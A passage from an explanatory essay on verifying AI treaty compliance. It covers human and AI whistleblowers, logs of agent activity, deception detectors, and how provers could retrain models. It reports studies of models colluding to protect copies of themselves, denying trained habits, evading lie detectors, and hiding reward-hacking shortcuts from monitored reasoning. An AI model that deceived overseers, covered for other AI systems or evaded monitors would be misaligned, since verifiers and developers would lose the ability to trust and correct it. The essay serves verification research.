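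The verifier used the power records to decide what to ask, so the technicians only had to answer ordinary questions about their work. They didn't need to be brave or to know that anything was wrong. The verifier would probably have missed the cooling failure in a general interview about undeclared training.

A tip can direct an inspection in the same way. If an engineer reports a hidden cluster in a converted smelter, the verifier can look for new power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, then ask to visit. Inspectors who find chips there can trace their serial numbers to the factory. If they find only an empty building, the verifier has avoided accusing a state on the basis of a false tip, like the informant Curveball's claims about Iraqi biological weapons.

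Routine inspections also help protect the engineer. If the verifier already visits several sites a month at random, including undeclared sites, it can add the smelter to the list without revealing that anyone talked. The agreement must allow such visits without a stated reason, which states with military secrets would be reluctant to accept.

Suppose physical checks have a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster within a year, and there is a 35% chance that at least one of the 85 people who know about it reports it. If the two were independent, the chance of discovering the cluster would be about 55% (1 − 0.70 × 0.65). The real figure would probably be lower, because a state that keeps its cluster small to avoid inspectors also needs fewer people to run it.

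## When AI systems do the work and hold the knowledge

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI, so a laboratory may need fewer engineers for the same training run. That would leave fewer people able to report a violation, and Baker and colleagues accept that this could make personnel-based verification less effective.

Suppose again that each person who knows of a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If automation cut the number who know from 85 to 10, the chance of at least one report within a year would fall from 35% to 5%. The real drop would probably be larger, because a government that needs only ten people can pick the ten it trusts most. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 1%. An interviewer would also have fewer accounts to compare, and couldn't catch two technicians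 contradicting each other if an AI agent had done both their jobs.

### How much of the work AI does

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. The 88% figure is fairly reassuring for a verifier, since someone who steers a change usually has some idea what it is for. But the figure could be the same whether one engineer supervises twenty agents or twenty engineers supervise one each, so it doesn't show how many people do the steering.

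OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports measurements of the company's own agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The result for training-run checks matters more here, because checking on a run is one way a junior engineer would learn that it exists.

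Anthropic may be further along. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

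Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at Google DeepMind control part of the computing budget and choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is. An agent with its own budget could in principle start a forbidden experiment that no employee had asked for or noticed. Every employee could then truthfully deny knowing of a violation, so even a perfect lie test would not reveal it.

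Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI can do all the engineering: the leaders of the organisation, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and the people who oversee AI systems in use. The leaders would know the most, but they are also the most likely to have ordered the violation. A maintenance worker may not know what the chips are doing but can still tell an inspector how many there are. Automation should therefore do more to weaken testimony about what a declared cluster was used for than testimony about whether a hidden cluster exists, at least until robots also build the data centres.

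### Keeping the agents' records

An AI agent works largely by reading and writing text. It receives instructions, issues commands to a computer and often writes out its reasoning, so a laboratory can keep a far more complete record of its work than any engineer could remember of their own. Scher and Thiergart suggest storing logs of relevant AI activities and giving a trusted verifier access to them.

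The staff who run the laboratory's computers could stop the logging, delete entries, or run the agents on a hidden cluster that has no logging. A hash of each day's log would expose later changes. The verifier could also compare the log with power records to look for unexplained work on declared clusters, but neither check would find a hidden cluster.

The logs would also contain some of the laboratory's most valuable secrets, which a company might redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but a rival government would probably want to see more.

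An AI system could read the logs inside a secure cluster and release only its conclusion. Baker and colleagues point out that such an auditor could investigate flexibly, as a human would, and that the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. They think it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough to do this.

A verifier should avoid using the prover's own model to check what that model did. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that the team trained to protect its own copies. The model accurately judged whether nearly all transcripts were dangerous, but it always passed as safe those in which a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons. It recognised these transcripts without any label.

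### Training AI systems to refuse and report

Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024, they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of serious research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Baker and colleagues add that developers could have to train automated engineers to be "AI whistleblowers" that try to report violations.

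The people who train the model could remove this behaviour or never put it in. Baker and colleagues note that those people would then be possible witnesses themselves. This would hinder a violator, but perhaps only slightly, since a few trusted engineers might be enough to do the work. A laboratory could also use a different model for the forbidden work, including one that anybody can download.

Anyone who controls the network could block the reports, and an agent on a hidden cluster might have no connection to the outside. The laboratory could also tell the agent that the cluster is on the declared list. Like the operators at Oak Ridge, the agent would then know of nothing to refuse or report.

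False reports could be a problem too. If a laboratory's agents did 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the verifier would receive ten false reports every day. (These figures are invented.)

Still, a verifier could test AI whistleblowers much more thoroughly than human ones. Lewis Bohn proposed staging an occasional fake violation to test people, but a verifier could stage thousands to test a copy of an AI model. The verifier would have to make sure that the copy was the same model the laboratory used, and that the model did not behave better because it recognised a test.

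### What a model could say as a witness

A verifier could also question the model directly. The first difficulty is that a finished model's weights don't normally change while it works, so once a job is over, the model usually has no memory of it beyond the notes and logs that the laboratory has kept. If the laboratory deletes those, the model can't answer questions about what happened in December, whereas an engineer would still remember.

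If the laboratory has kept the whole session, the verifier can restore it and question the agent as though the job had just ended. An unexpected question can surprise an engineer only once, but the verifier can try it on a model a thousand times from the same starting point. She can also show the entry log to some copies and withhold it from others, since the copies can't tell each other what they saw or said.

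The answers may still be false. FAR.AI's team trained another model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this habit. The model denied it convincingly unless the questioner gave a password. A questioner could not have detected the habit from these denials, so the team argues for examining what happens inside the model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

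As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these while the model gives answers that they have already labelled honest or deceptive, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. If *h* is the list of activations, the detector learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *c*, and estimates the probability that an answer is deceptive as

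*P*(deceptive) = 1 / [1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *c*)]

It flags the answer if this probability is above a chosen cutoff. The brain-scan classifiers worked in much the same way, but a computer can record every activation exactly.

FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that even simple detectors identify 95 to 99% of deceptive AI responses. That is better than almost any result for lie detection in people, but it doesn't measure how many honest answers a detector would wrongly flag.

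A detector might also let an interviewer avoid relying on the model's own choice of answer. FAR.AI's team suggests asking the model a question such as whether it has told the user everything the user would expect, filling in "yes" as its answer, and checking whether the detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. A verifier could fill in "this cluster was declared" in the same way. As in the concealed information test, the model would not have to volunteer anything. It is still unclear whether this works in practice.

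### Training a model against the detector

*Avoiding AI Deception* mainly examines what happens when developers use a lie detector in training. The researchers created 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a set of facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicted the facts. They trained a detector on 5% of the conversations. They then simulated human raters who preferred the deceptive answer 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, but preferred the truthful answer 88% of the time if the detector flagged it. Finally, they trained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to give answers that these raters would like.

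The training could make a model more honest or more evasive. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained model lied less than a quarter of the time. When it caught 60 to 70%, the model lied more than 85% of the time under one training method. In that method, the model tries out its own answers, so it has more chances to discover which lies the detector misses. Models that learned only from ready-made pairs of answers lied about half as often on average.

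Penalising the model for drifting from an honest original also helped. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty cut the rate of lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. Models that still lied almost always evaded the detector they had trained against.

These results are encouraging for a company that wants an honest model, since it can choose a sensitive detector and the safer training method. A prover with something to hide would choose a less sensitive detector and the riskier method. The verifier could keep its own detector secret, but the prover could build similar detectors and train the model until it got past all of them.

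FAR.AI's more recent work found surprisingly little evasion of such detectors in one kind of ordinary reinforcement learning. The team argues that a model can't easily suppress its internal representations without becoming less capable. This reduces the worry that a model will learn to evade a detector by accident, but it is much weaker evidence that a government couldn't make a model do so on purpose.

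Something similar can happen to a model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google reported that its penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. Over the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

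Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, according to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the shortcuts also increased by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model. Google applied the penalty by mistake, but a laboratory that wanted clean logs could do so deliberately.

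### When is a model lying?

To find out how well a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and give three main reasons why it is hard to identify.

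- A deceptive answer may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, for example, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, and it may only be playing a part.
- The instructions may change what the model treats as true, in which case its false answer is honest.

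The first distinction may not matter to a verifier, since a false denial of a hidden training run is equally false whether it is strategic or a reflex, but it may greatly affect whether the detector works. If a laboratory trained its model to answer "no" whenever anyone mentioned undeclared clusters, a detector trained only on strategic lies might miss the false denial. A laboratory could also exploit the third problem by telling its model that the cluster was declared, so that the model would answer sincerely.

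Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, without trying to establish its motives, or deliberately train models to deceive and study those. They could also collect cases of deception that arise naturally, or hope that detectors trained on simple lies will work on complicated ones. Finally, they could use a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues thought this was sound for the models of 2025 but might not remain so, and Google's accident shows one way it could fail. Smith and colleagues expect all these methods to help but not to be enough.

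Polygraph researchers also have trouble establishing the truth, but for a different reason. In a real investigation, a suspect generally knows whether he is lying, but the researchers don't. Researchers studying a model can know exactly what it read and wrote and still be unsure whether to call its output a lie.

### A witness that its owner can retrain

Copying and re-running a model avoids some of the problems that make human lie tests hard to evaluate. A verifier could give one model thousands of jobs on imaginary clusters, some declared and some not, and measure how often a detector wrongly flagged its honest answers. It can't do that with an engineer, who would get tired, remember the earlier questions and work out what the test was for. But the model might also recognise that the clusters were imaginary, so the measured error rate could be wrong for a real case.

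Copies of a model, however, all share the same mistakes and false beliefs, so thousands of them can't serve as thousands of independent witnesses. A government that wants 85 engineers to lie has to persuade or frighten each of them, and any one may change her mind. If it successfully retrains a model to lie, every copy will give the false answer.

The verifier could make this harder by requiring laboratories to deposit a copy of each model, with the logs of its work, in a secure cluster before they know what the verifier will ask. Later retraining wouldn't affect the deposited copy. But the deposit would have to include the weights, which are among a laboratory's most closely guarded assets. A laboratory that planned its violation in advance could also retrain the model before depositing it.
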